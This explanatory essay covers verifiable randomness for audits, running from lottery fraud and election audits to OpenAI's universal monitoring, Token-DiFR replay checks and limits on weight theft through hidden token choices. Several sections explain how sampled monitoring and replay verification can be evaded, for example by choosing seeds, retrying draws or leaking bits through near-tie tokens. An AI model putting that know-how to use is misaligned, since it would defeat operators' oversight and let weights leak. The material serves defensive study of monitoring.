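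In a two-day game with one inspection, suppose the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds, while the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5 if the inspector catches it. By von Stengel's formulas, committing to the wheel cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.67 to 0.33. The inspection probabilities are the same with or without the commitment. The loss falls only because the violator is certain that the inspector will follow those probabilities, so the benefit is lost if either side can tamper with the wheel.

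### Two draws that failed

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for a group of US state lotteries, and he wrote the software that some of them used to draw winning numbers. The software normally took its seed from a radiation counter. Tipton added code that took effect on three dates in the year, if the draw also fell on certain days of the week and late enough in the evening. The software then took its seed from values he could work out beforehand, which left few enough possible results to buy a ticket for each.

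In December 2010, at a Des Moines petrol station, Tipton bought a ticket that won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. The lottery never paid it out, because the people who came forward with the ticket would not say who had bought it. Investigators released the shop's security video in 2014, and colleagues recognised Tipton. Prosecutors linked the scheme to draws in several other states from 2005 onwards. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

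The numbers drawn did not expose him, because the generator worked properly on all other dates and one draw of a few numbers is far too little data for a statistical test. Investigators found the code only when they examined a machine that Wisconsin had kept. The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls likewise produced output that looked ordinary to everyone but the attacker.

The other failure was an accident in the US diversity visa programme, which offers immigrant visas to people from countries that send few immigrants. The law requires the government to choose among applicants at random. For the 2012 programme, the State Department received about 15 million entries over 30 days from October 5, 2010. It posted the results on May 1, 2011, but around 90% of those selected had entered on the first two days. The department cancelled the results on May 13, after about 22,000 people had learned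 that they had been chosen.

The department blamed a programming error and reported no sign of a deliberate act. It held a new draw that July, and a federal court rejected a lawsuit from people who had lost their places. This fault was much easier to see than Tipton's, because anyone with the entry dates could notice a pattern among tens of thousands of winners. In both cases, though, outsiders could not check the draw themselves, so entrants to the second visa lottery had to trust the department to run it correctly.

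### Fixing the cases before drawing the seed

Joshua Kroll and six co-authors used the visa lottery as an example in "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article about how to hold officials responsible for decisions that computers make. They argued that publishing the program's source code would not let anyone prove that a particular outcome came from a fair run, because almost any result is possible in a random draw and running the program again gives a different one.

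Their remedy starts with a commitment, a published cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a value without revealing it. The official commits to the program and the list of entries, then derives every random choice from a single seed that nobody could have chosen or predicted. A checker who has the seed can repeat the draw exactly and compare the results. Tipton's extra code would have failed this check because the winning numbers would not have followed from the published seed.

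In a risk-limiting audit, election officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and enlarge the sample if the evidence for the reported winner is too weak. Before drawing the sample, they fix a manifest that lists how many ballots are in each container. In Colorado, officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to make a seed of at least 20 digits, which has about 66 bits of entropy. A published algorithm turns the seed into a list of ballots, and anyone who attended the meeting can repeat the calculation.

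Choosing an election audit's random seed after the ballots are fixed prevents a dishonest official from learning which ballots the auditors will open and correcting only those. After that point, knowing the seed doesn't help anyone cheat, and publishing it lets others check the result. The seed therefore has to stay unknown only until the records are fixed, unlike an encryption key, which has to stay secret for as long as it protects anything. An operator who reviews a sample of an agent's actions could apply the same rule by drawing the sample after the actions are logged.

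Auditors can replace dice, which are slow and require witnesses, with a randomness beacon that publishes fresh random values on a schedule. NIST runs one, and its project describes a simple way to use it for audits. The auditor publishes a statement of what the audit covers, waits for the next beacon value, and hashes the two together to get the seed for the random selection.

A beacon with a single operator requires trust in that operator. The drand network, run by a group called the League of Entropy, divides that trust among many members. Each member holds a share of a signing key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign the current round number. The random value is a hash of that signature. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members cannot try several and publish the one they like, and a group smaller than the minimum cannot compute the value early.

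Some public sources lack these properties. On the Ethereum blockchain, participants due to act last in a round can bias the random value by withholding their contributions.

*Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in a common alternative, the verifiable random function. The function's owner uses a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking value and prove that the value is correct. Since the key fixes all the values in advance, an owner who colludes with whoever picks the input can predict the result. Even if the owner is honest, someone who can influence the input may be able to obtain many values and submit only the best.

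Yeoh and colleagues also object that beacons are not publicly verifiable, although anyone can check a drand signature. The check proves that the value is the only one the network could have issued for that round, but not that nobody knew it beforehand. If enough members colluded, they could compute future values. Yeoh and colleagues instead propose a system in which a quantum computer has to answer a challenge, derived from the latest blockchain entry, faster than an ordinary computer could fake the answer. Checking the answers takes a lot of computation, and for a routine audit the risk of collusion across a large network seems easier to accept.

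### NoCherry

A company that keeps its test questions private, to stop them leaking into models' training data, may want to show a sample to prove the questions are good. Outsiders can't tell whether the company drew the sample at random or picked the best questions. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol for this problem.

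The data holder hashes each item together with a secret random value, so that nobody can confirm a guess about an item by hashing it. It signs the list of hashes, the sampling rate and the current round number of the drand beacon, and sends this commitment to several independent servers. The commitment and the beacon value from two rounds later together determine the sample. Rounds are three seconds apart, which leaves the holder between two and five seconds to reach every server. Each server signs a receipt if it accepts the commitment, and must refuse one that arrives too late. After the beacon value is published, the holder must reveal the selected items, and any item it fails to produce counts as a failure. Anyone with the receipts can repeat the selection.

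If the sample contains m of n items and k of the n are bad, the chance that it includes at least one bad item is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. At a 10% rate, a single bad item is in the sample with probability 0.10, and for fifty bad items the probability exceeds 0.99. The size of the collection hardly matters. With ten bad items, the chance is 0.67 in a collection of 100 and 0.65 in one of 10,000. Random audits are therefore good at finding widespread faults and poor at finding isolated ones.

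These figures assume one draw. A dishonest holder could register the same data several times, reordering the items or adding a dummy item each time, and publish only the most favorable draw. Each version gives an independent sample, so the holder escapes unless every sample contains a bad item. With g attempts, the probability of escape is 1 − Pᵍ. For 1,000 items with ten bad ones, it rises from 0.35 with one attempt to 0.88 with five.

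The effect on deterrence is even greater. With one bad item and a 10% rate, the chance that all five samples include it is 1 in 100,000. To remove the incentive, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain instead of nine times. The beacon does not help, because each of the five draws is perfectly random and the holder is *choosing* the seed in the sense used earlier.

NoCherry requires whoever will rely on the audit to fix a name for the commitment and a set of servers before the audit begins. Every server in the set must issue a receipt. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, so one honest server is enough to prevent a second commitment under that name from getting a complete set of receipts, even if the others collude with the holder.

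The holder might still abandon a bad draw, claim that a server did not respond, and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the relying party asks the servers directly what they registered under the old name. If any server has a commitment signed by the holder, the audit under the old name stands, and it fails without a full set of receipts.

This strictness also makes an honest holder fail if their message reaches one server late. In tests with three servers on a local network and deliberate delays of up to three seconds, holders who used their own clocks got all three receipts in 126 of 140 trials. Those who relied on the latest round reported by a public relay, which was often out of date, succeeded in only 39 of 70. All the failures with the holders' own clocks came at delays of 2.5 seconds or more, so a later selection round would probably avoid most of them. With the rule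 that fixes the round, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct beacon value, whereas without it the servers often ended up with different samples.

The naming rule protects only someone who insists on one name. A holder who can freely create new identities can run unlimited audits, so Karamuk and colleagues rely on the surrounding organisation to admit each participant only once. They plan to use the protocol in a shared video benchmark but have not yet deployed the current version. The published tests measured the draw and the resources it required, but did not measure whether the audits improved anyone's data.

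An operator of agents could use the protocol to commit to each hour's log and let outsiders inspect a sample they know to be random. An operator checking its own agents has less need for the protocol, because calling a secure generator after the log closes would work as well. In either case, a random sample cannot reveal actions that were never logged. Dresher warned of this problem in 1962, noting that the inspected party might tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws. Election officials use a separate audit to check that the ballots are complete.

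### Monitoring everything

An automated monitor can examine far more than a person can, so AI developers can choose not to sample at all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described the company's move in this direction. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of its strongest models, and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The company described this partial coverage as a choice by type of work, not as a random sample. Selecting this way leaves the same kinds of work unmonitored every time, so its effectiveness depends on judging the risks correctly.

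Under the new system, small detectors read the model's internal activity at "every sampled token", meaning every token the model generates. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

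OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For its stronger Astra model, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the arrangement "universal monitoring of full trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole record of what a model thinks and does during a task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists four automated layers of internal monitoring, from the small detectors to automated investigation, followed by a human response.

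Monitoring every run removes the need for random selection, so nobody can gain by predicting which runs will be examined, and a compromised generator can't steer the monitor away from any of them. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If that figure fell in proportion to coverage, monitoring a random tenth of runs would take about 2%, but it would miss a single dangerous episode nine times out of ten. Sampling could be acceptable for a fault that recurs thousands of times, but it is hard to defend when the risk is that a model breaks into another company's systems once.

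Random selection is still useful when a monitor checks every record. Reviewers mainly read the records it flags, so they find its false alarms but not its misses. To estimate the misses, they can read a random sample of the unflagged records. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged records contain a problem they would have recognised. The October account lists audits of current internal traffic among OpenAI's tests of its monitoring. Such an audit can support this kind of estimate only if the draw is as hard to predict or repeat as one for a ballot count.

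## Tests of defences

The best-tested defence against tampered random numbers is inference verification, which checks an answer by replaying it. If a server records the seed behind each answer, someone with a trusted copy of the model can work out which tokens the sampler should have picked and compare them with the tokens the server sent. This finds tampering only after it has happened, so operators also need ways to make sure that the random numbers are sound beforehand.

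### How a replay check works

Karvonen and colleagues designed the Token-DiFR method with recent failures in mind, to check whether a provider runs a model as advertised. On a rough measure of tool use, some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time. At Anthropic, a bug that went unnoticed for weeks kept the sampler from picking the most likely tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

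The provider and the verifier first agree on the model, its numerical precision, the temperature, the filters and the seed. The provider generates an answer. The verifier then feeds the prompt and the whole answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. Because the text already exists, the verifier can compute the scores for every position in parallel, typically at three to five times the speed of generation. It regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed, adds it to the scores, and finds the token v that it would have drawn at each position. If the provider's token is c, the gap at that position is

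δ = (z_v + T·g_v) − (z_c + T·g_c)

where z is a token's score from the model, g its noise and T the temperature.

In the earlier file report example, the noise made "unsafe" win with a total of 0.30, ahead of "safe" at −0.70 and "unknown" at −1.94. The gap is zero if the provider also reports "unsafe", 1.0 if it reports "safe", and about 2.2 if it reports "unknown". Rounding differences between two machines can reverse a near-tie and produce a small gap, but rarely a large one. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from set-ups known to be honest.

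A check without the seed is easier to fool because it can only measure how probable the text is under the model, which a provider can adjust. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that ran a cheaper version of the model, with each weight compressed to 4 bits, and lowered the temperature until the average probability of its text matched the original's. The probability check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

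Checks on the model's internal activity do not verify how the text was chosen. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues also built, recognises a 4-bit model from as few as two tokens. But it confirms only that the activity fits the text, so a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and pass. An attack that replaces only the random numbers would also pass. Cryptographic proofs could in principle cover the whole computation without a replay, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

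### Detection rates

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to answer 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. The paper's text reports about a million tokens per set-up, but its tables show roughly 400,000 to 800,000. Some set-ups had no deliberate fault but ran on different GPUs or software. Others had one deliberate fault, such as a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

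The table shows how well the average gap separated faulty from honest batches on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the "8-bit cache" column, the provider saves memory by storing intermediate results less precisely.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
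|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Across the three models, reliably detecting a wrong seed took about 100 to 500 tokens, because most tokens are nearly certain whatever the random numbers are. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens, 79% of Qwen3-8B's and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's matched the verifier's.

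These figures may be optimistic for a single answer. The researchers drew each batch of tokens at random from a collection of answers, and a verifier can probably learn more from 100 tokens drawn from many answers than from 100 consecutive tokens in one. It might learn nothing about the seed from an agent's short command, in which almost every token is certain.

The check is weaker when the provider and verifier use different hardware or software. The two smaller models matched the verifier on about 99% of tokens in every honest set-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on 99.9% when both sides used the same GPUs and software, 98% when the provider split the model across four GPUs, 97% on an older type of GPU and 95% under Hugging Face's software. The paper's headline figure of over 98% therefore doesn't hold for every honest set-up. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main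 comparison because they differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did. Even without those runs, the verifier could not reliably detect the small temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When both sides used the same GPUs and software, it detected every fault within a few thousand tokens.

An attacker may tamper with only occasional draws. The closest test used a simulated bug that, 1% of the time, ignored the model's scores and picked between the two most likely tokens with equal probability. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, the average gap did not reveal the bug, but a score that counted only the largest gaps separated the batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

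Detecting one altered word is harder still. Suppose an attacker makes the agent in the file example write "safe" instead of "unsafe", leaving a gap of 1.0. When the provider and verifier both ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same equipment, only one or two honest tokens in 10,000 had a gap that large, so the word would stand out. With the provider on the older GPUs, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 honest tokens had a gap that large, so an honest 1,000-token answer could easily contain several. To protect individual decisions, an operator would have to run the verifier on equipment that matches the provider's.

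Customers can use the method today at temperature zero, where it needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services for Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Outputs from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with their advertised precision. Those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, although an older prompt format probably explains much of the difference for the last two. The audit does not test random numbers, because greedy decoding uses none, and a dishonest provider could behave well at temperature zero but cheat at other temperatures.

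Checking ordinary requests requires a seed for each one, the exact sampling code and the model's weights. If a company keeps its weights private, its customers can't run the check, though the company can check its own servers. The experiments didn't cover speculative decoding, where checking would require the server to record how it accepted each token.

### A limit on leaked weights

Rinberg and colleagues applied the same kind of score to the intruder described earlier, who hides a model's weights in its answers. In their design, a separate machine logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random selection. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, replaying 460 of them gives a 99% chance of including at least one such answer.

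The intruder can avoid detection only by choosing tokens that the verifier would accept, and a choice between two such tokens carries one bit. Rinberg and colleagues added up the bits available from these choices without assuming a particular method of hiding data, so their total is an upper bound on how much data any method consistent with their assumptions could hide.

The score alone was not quite enough, because about 0.1% of the honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible score. The team also checked how high each doubtful token ranked among the model's choices. A doubtful token in the top eight could carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 17 for one from anywhere in the vocabulary.

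Tests of the check covered four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5%, slowing theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The factor of 200 seems to come from comparing the ceiling with an intruder who can send any tokens at all, at about 17 bits each. Such an intruder would produce gibberish, which much simpler filters detect. A more realistic intruder hides the data in natural text and can send no more than the entropy of the model's choices, which averaged about 0.39 bits per token on the same model in the Token-DiFR experiments. Half a percent of 17 bits is about 0.09 bits, so replay would slow this intruder by a factor of only four or five. This estimate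 is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but the benefit against a careful intruder is clearly far below 200.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² and the introduction as 10⁻²%. A million honest tokens would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

### When the attacker selects the seed

Both methods measure how far the tokens depart from those the recorded seed would produce. Replay can therefore expose draws that don't follow from that seed, but it can't show that an attacker selected the seed. This limitation is an inference from how the score works, since neither study tested an attacker-selected seed.

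Rinberg and colleagues recognise the problem but assume that a trusted cryptographic generator produces the seed and ties it to the request. They also assume that the attacker cannot set or bias the seed, or restart the generation until a favourable draw appears. If these assumptions fail, they write, the verifier's guarantees "degrade sharply".

An operator can enforce the assumption about retries by counting them. If a server may generate an answer at most eight times, choosing among the results conveys at most 3 bits and gives an attacker less than a 1% chance of obtaining an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An attacker who can choose the seed freely can leak more. The 32-bit seeds that Mächtle and colleagues recovered from text can carry 32 bits per answer, or 0.064 bits per token over 500 tokens. That is close to the most that an intruder could leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B by other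 means under the replay check, and it would cause no mismatch. A longer seed prevents guessing but lets an attacker who chooses it send a longer message.

The paper is inconsistent about who might set the seed. Its basic threat model lets outside users specify seeds with their requests, but a later assumption forbids any adversary from doing so. For theft of weights, whether an outside user or an intruder on the server picks the seed probably matters more than the paper suggests. An intruder can use the seed to carry weights out, whereas an outside user learns nothing from a seed they picked, so that seed cannot itself carry weights out, though they might choose it to create more near-ties. For steering an agent, the danger is a seed set by anyone other than the person relying on the answer.

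### Replacing weak generators in running software

RNGGuard, the tool that Prabhu and colleagues built after their survey of machine learning libraries, is meant to prevent bad draws instead of detecting them. It first searches a library's source code for every function that depends, directly or indirectly, on a basic random number call. The programmer then loads RNGGuard before the library, and RNGGuard replaces those calls with its own versions while the program runs, so nobody has to edit or rebuild the library.

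In static mode, RNGGuard supplies a generator seeded by the operating system whenever the program has not specified one, and a cryptographically secure generator where the numbers protect privacy. In dynamic mode, it also runs statistical tests on samples of 100 numbers and warns the user when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Even a perfect generator would trigger that warning about once in a hundred tests.

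Prabhu and colleagues measured the added running time by training a small image classifier for one pass through its data. Without privacy protection, static mode raised the time from 15 to 22 seconds, an overhead of 47%, and dynamic mode raised it to 132 seconds. With privacy noise added, they report overheads of 16.5% for static mode and 650% for dynamic mode. In a separate set of timings, dynamic mode raised the time from 55 to 571 seconds, an overhead of more than 900%. Running the tests alongside the training reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing only a tenth of the sequences reduced it to 108.

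That last version has "randomized" in its name, but it uses a counter to pick every tenth sequence. An attacker whose code can see the counter could avoid detection by tampering only with the other nine. The tests would also miss a well-designed backdoored generator, however often they ran. They did detect a cruder attack, in which the researchers changed a function so that a model's starting weights followed the wrong distribution.

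Static mode is the more useful part because it replaces a guessable seed with an unpredictable one with moderate overhead. It would need more work to protect the text an agent generates. Prabhu and colleagues tested it on training, not on text generation, and the PyTorch functions they list as covered do not include *exponential_*, which vLLM uses to make its Gumbel noise. An operator may also have set a seed on purpose, and vLLM sets one by default. RNGGuard works by replacing functions in memory, so malicious code in the same program could presumably replace them again.

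### NIST's standards for random bits

The main American reference for keys and login tokens is NIST's three-part SP 800-90 series. Part A, which once included Dual EC, specifies the deterministic algorithms that expand a seed. NIST says the algorithms it now approves are based on hash functions and block ciphers. A serious weakness in one of those functions or ciphers could also weaken the generators built on it. In 2025, NIST announced that it was planning a second revision of Part A.

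Part B covers the entropy sources that supply the seeds. Developers must estimate how much entropy a source provides and run continuous health tests, such as a check for values that repeat too often. Such a check should detect a processor that returns zero in a tenth of its readings, provided it examines the values that software receives. The requirements are strict enough that many common sources, including Linux's /dev/random, cannot pass validation, according to SafeLogic's *Introduction to the SP 800-90 Series Requirements on Random Number Generation*. SafeLogic sells validated cryptographic software, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty. A source that fails validation is not necessarily weak.

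Part C explains how to join an algorithm from part A to a source from part B. NIST completed it in September 2025. Its announcement, NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions*, lists four classes:

- RBG1 has no entropy source of its own and gets its seed from another generator.
- RBG2 has a source that it can use to reseed.
- RBG3 draws on a source continuously, so that its output has full entropy.
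- RBGC is a chain in which one generator seeds the next.

If an attacker learns the state of an RBG1 device, they can predict every later output, because the device cannot add fresh entropy. An RBG2 device can recover by reseeding. Each of the copied sandboxes described earlier needs new entropy in the same way before it creates a key.

The security target is numerical. In slides on an earlier draft, Turan (2021) considers an attacker who performs 2ʷ computations and sees up to 2⁶⁴ bits of output. If the generator has a strength of s bits, the attacker's chance of telling it from an ideal source should be at most

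½ + 2^(w − s − 1) + ε

where ε is no more than 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4 billion. With a strength of 256 bits, even 2¹⁰⁰ computations add almost nothing to the attacker's chances.

The series is also meant for non-cryptographic uses, but it covers only the generator. A program can call a validated generator and other code can then overwrite the result, which is how SeedHijack works.

### Combining independent sources

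A system can protect itself against one bad source by combining it with others, most simply with the XOR operation described earlier. Suppose a is an n-bit string from a sound source, b comes from a suspect one, and r = a ⊕ b. For any fixed b, each possible r corresponds to exactly one a. Since all values of a are equally likely, each value of r has probability 2⁻ⁿ. An attacker who knows b, or even chose it, still learns nothing about r.

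If b is always zero, as in the faulty AMD readings, r equals a. If b comes from a generator with a back door, a hides the structure that the attacker needs. Because a is new each time, this avoids the flaw in reusing one secret mask. Combining two independent, biased sources also reduces the bias. If one produces a 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.9, their XOR is 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, which is closer to one half than either.

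Combining sources works only if they are independent. If the suspect source can read a before producing b, it can output a ⊕ c for any chosen c, which makes the result c. With more sources, a malicious one that contributes last and can read all the other values has the same complete control. Two devices that share a manufacturer or a driver may also fail together. Combining sources also doesn't protect against code that replaces the result afterwards. For example, mixing the operating system's output into You and colleagues' stored quantum numbers would have stopped someone who could only read the file, but not someone who controlled the sampler.

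NIST's rules let a system use a source without trusting it. SafeLogic describes a class of generator that XORs its algorithm's output with additional entropy, so a failure of either part alone need not ruin the result. Under guidance proposed for part C, which Hill (2026) outlines, at least one source must have passed validation, and a system may count entropy only from validated sources. This is a sensible way to use a chip or service of uncertain quality, since the system must be safe without it.

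### Secret before use, open to checking afterwards

Auditors want to know a seed so that they can repeat the computation, but nobody else should know it while it is still useful for prediction. vLLM's default seed of 0 makes replay easy, while a fresh seed that nobody records keeps the seed secret. Published designs provide most of the benefits of both replay and secrecy by controlling when the seed is revealed, or to whom.

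In the simplest approach, the provider commits to a secret seed before it receives a prompt and reveals the seed after answering. The verifier checks the seed against the commitment and then replays the answer. Knowing the draws gives no advantage by then because they are over. The provider must use a new seed for each answer, because revealing one that still feeds later requests would expose those answers in advance. The seed must also be long, since a reader with the model can work out a 32-bit seed from the text.

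A commitment proves that the provider fixed the seed early but not that it picked the seed at random. A provider that can guess the prompt could search for a favourable seed before committing to it. The cryptographer Manuel Blum described a remedy in his 1981 method for tossing a coin by telephone. One party commits to a value, the other then announces its own, and the result depends on both. A customer could send a value with each prompt, and the server could hash it with the provider's committed value to get the seed. Neither side could then control the seed alone. The provider could still refuse to reveal its value after an unfavourable result, so the customer would have to treat a refusal as a failed check.

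This would close much of the gap left by replay, because an intruder on the server could no longer search for a suitable seed once the commitment was public. It wouldn't help if the customer were working with the intruder. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested such an arrangement.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking models that run on a network of untrusted machines, uses the same order of events to choose what to check. Each machine first commits to all its intermediate results by publishing a single hash of them. Once every machine has done so, the protocol hashes the published values together to get a public seed, which selects the positions to inspect. A machine therefore can't change its results after the positions are selected. In principle, though, the last machine to publish already has the others' hashes, so it could try several false versions of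 its own results and commit to the one least likely to be caught. A deadline would limit the number of attempts, and adding to the seed a beacon value released after the last commitment would remove the advantage.

Rinberg and colleagues limit who can use the seed. A trusted system holds a secret key K and computes the random numbers as a hash of K and the recorded seed. Someone who steals the log of seeds can't predict or reproduce anything without K, while a verifier with access to K can replay every answer. In a stricter version, the hash also includes the text so far, and the inference server must ask the trusted system for each new random number. An intruder on the server must then choose each token before learning the random number for the next, which prevents a search through possible continuations. The team expects the overhead to be small compared with running the model, but reports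 no measurements. Outsiders can't check anything under this design unless they trust whoever holds K.

Another option is to keep the seed secret permanently. In one version of the system that Yeoh and colleagues propose, a party commits to a seed in advance and later gives a zero-knowledge proof that a sample follows correctly from it. The proof does not disclose the seed, so the party can use it again. Proofs for an entire language model are too slow, but proving only the random numbers would take much less computation. A verifier could check those numbers and replay the model itself as usual. This combination is also untested, and the party would still have to fix the seed before knowing which results it would produce.
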